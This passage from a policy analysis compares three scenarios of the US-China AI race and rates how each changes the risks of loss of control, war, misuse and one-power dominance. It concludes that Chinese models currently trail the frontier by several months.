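The danger of the race depends on how far China's focus on applications goes. In the first case below, Chinese companies stop trying to match the frontier and concentrate on using existing models. In the second, they stay within several months of the frontier, as they have since 2023. In the third, both governments put their resources behind reaching AGI first.

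| | Loss of control | War | Misuse | Dominance by one power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China only applies AI** | Lower, but American companies still race each other | Accidents with military AI; little reason for a first strike unless the American lead alarms Beijing | Lower, since new Chinese open models fall further behind the frontier | Higher, because no foreign rival is close to the American companies |
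| **China follows closely** | Higher, because more companies develop powerful models and Americans feel pressure to hurry | Accidents with military AI; a small gap makes a decisive advantage less likely | Highest while near-frontier weights are free and safeguards are weak | Lowest, unless self-improving AI makes a short lead decisive |
| **Both sprint** | Highest, because both sides cut safety work | Highest, because each may fear that the other is about to win | High, though secrecy may keep the best weights from criminals | High, with either country as the possible winner |

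These are judgements about whether each risk rises or falls, and a single event could outweigh any of them. No case is safest in every respect. If China falls far behind, the software it releases to the world is less dangerous, but the United States is left with a lead that American institutions might not be able to protect from misuse. If China follows closely, lasting dominance is harder for anyone to achieve, but almost everyone can get hacking tools.

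The evidence from late 2026 fits the second case best. Chinese models trail by about four to eight months, depending on the test, and several of the best are free to download. The state focuses on adoption, the armed forces look for ways to use commercial models, and the companies copy, invent and sell at the same time. The first case doesn't fit companies that say they want AGI and have raised billions of dollars to improve their models. The third would require far more concentrated compute than anyone has found in China. Z.ai comes closest to the third case. Its two-year project on self-improving AI would begin to look like part of a sprint if Beijing gave the company a large share of the country's chips.
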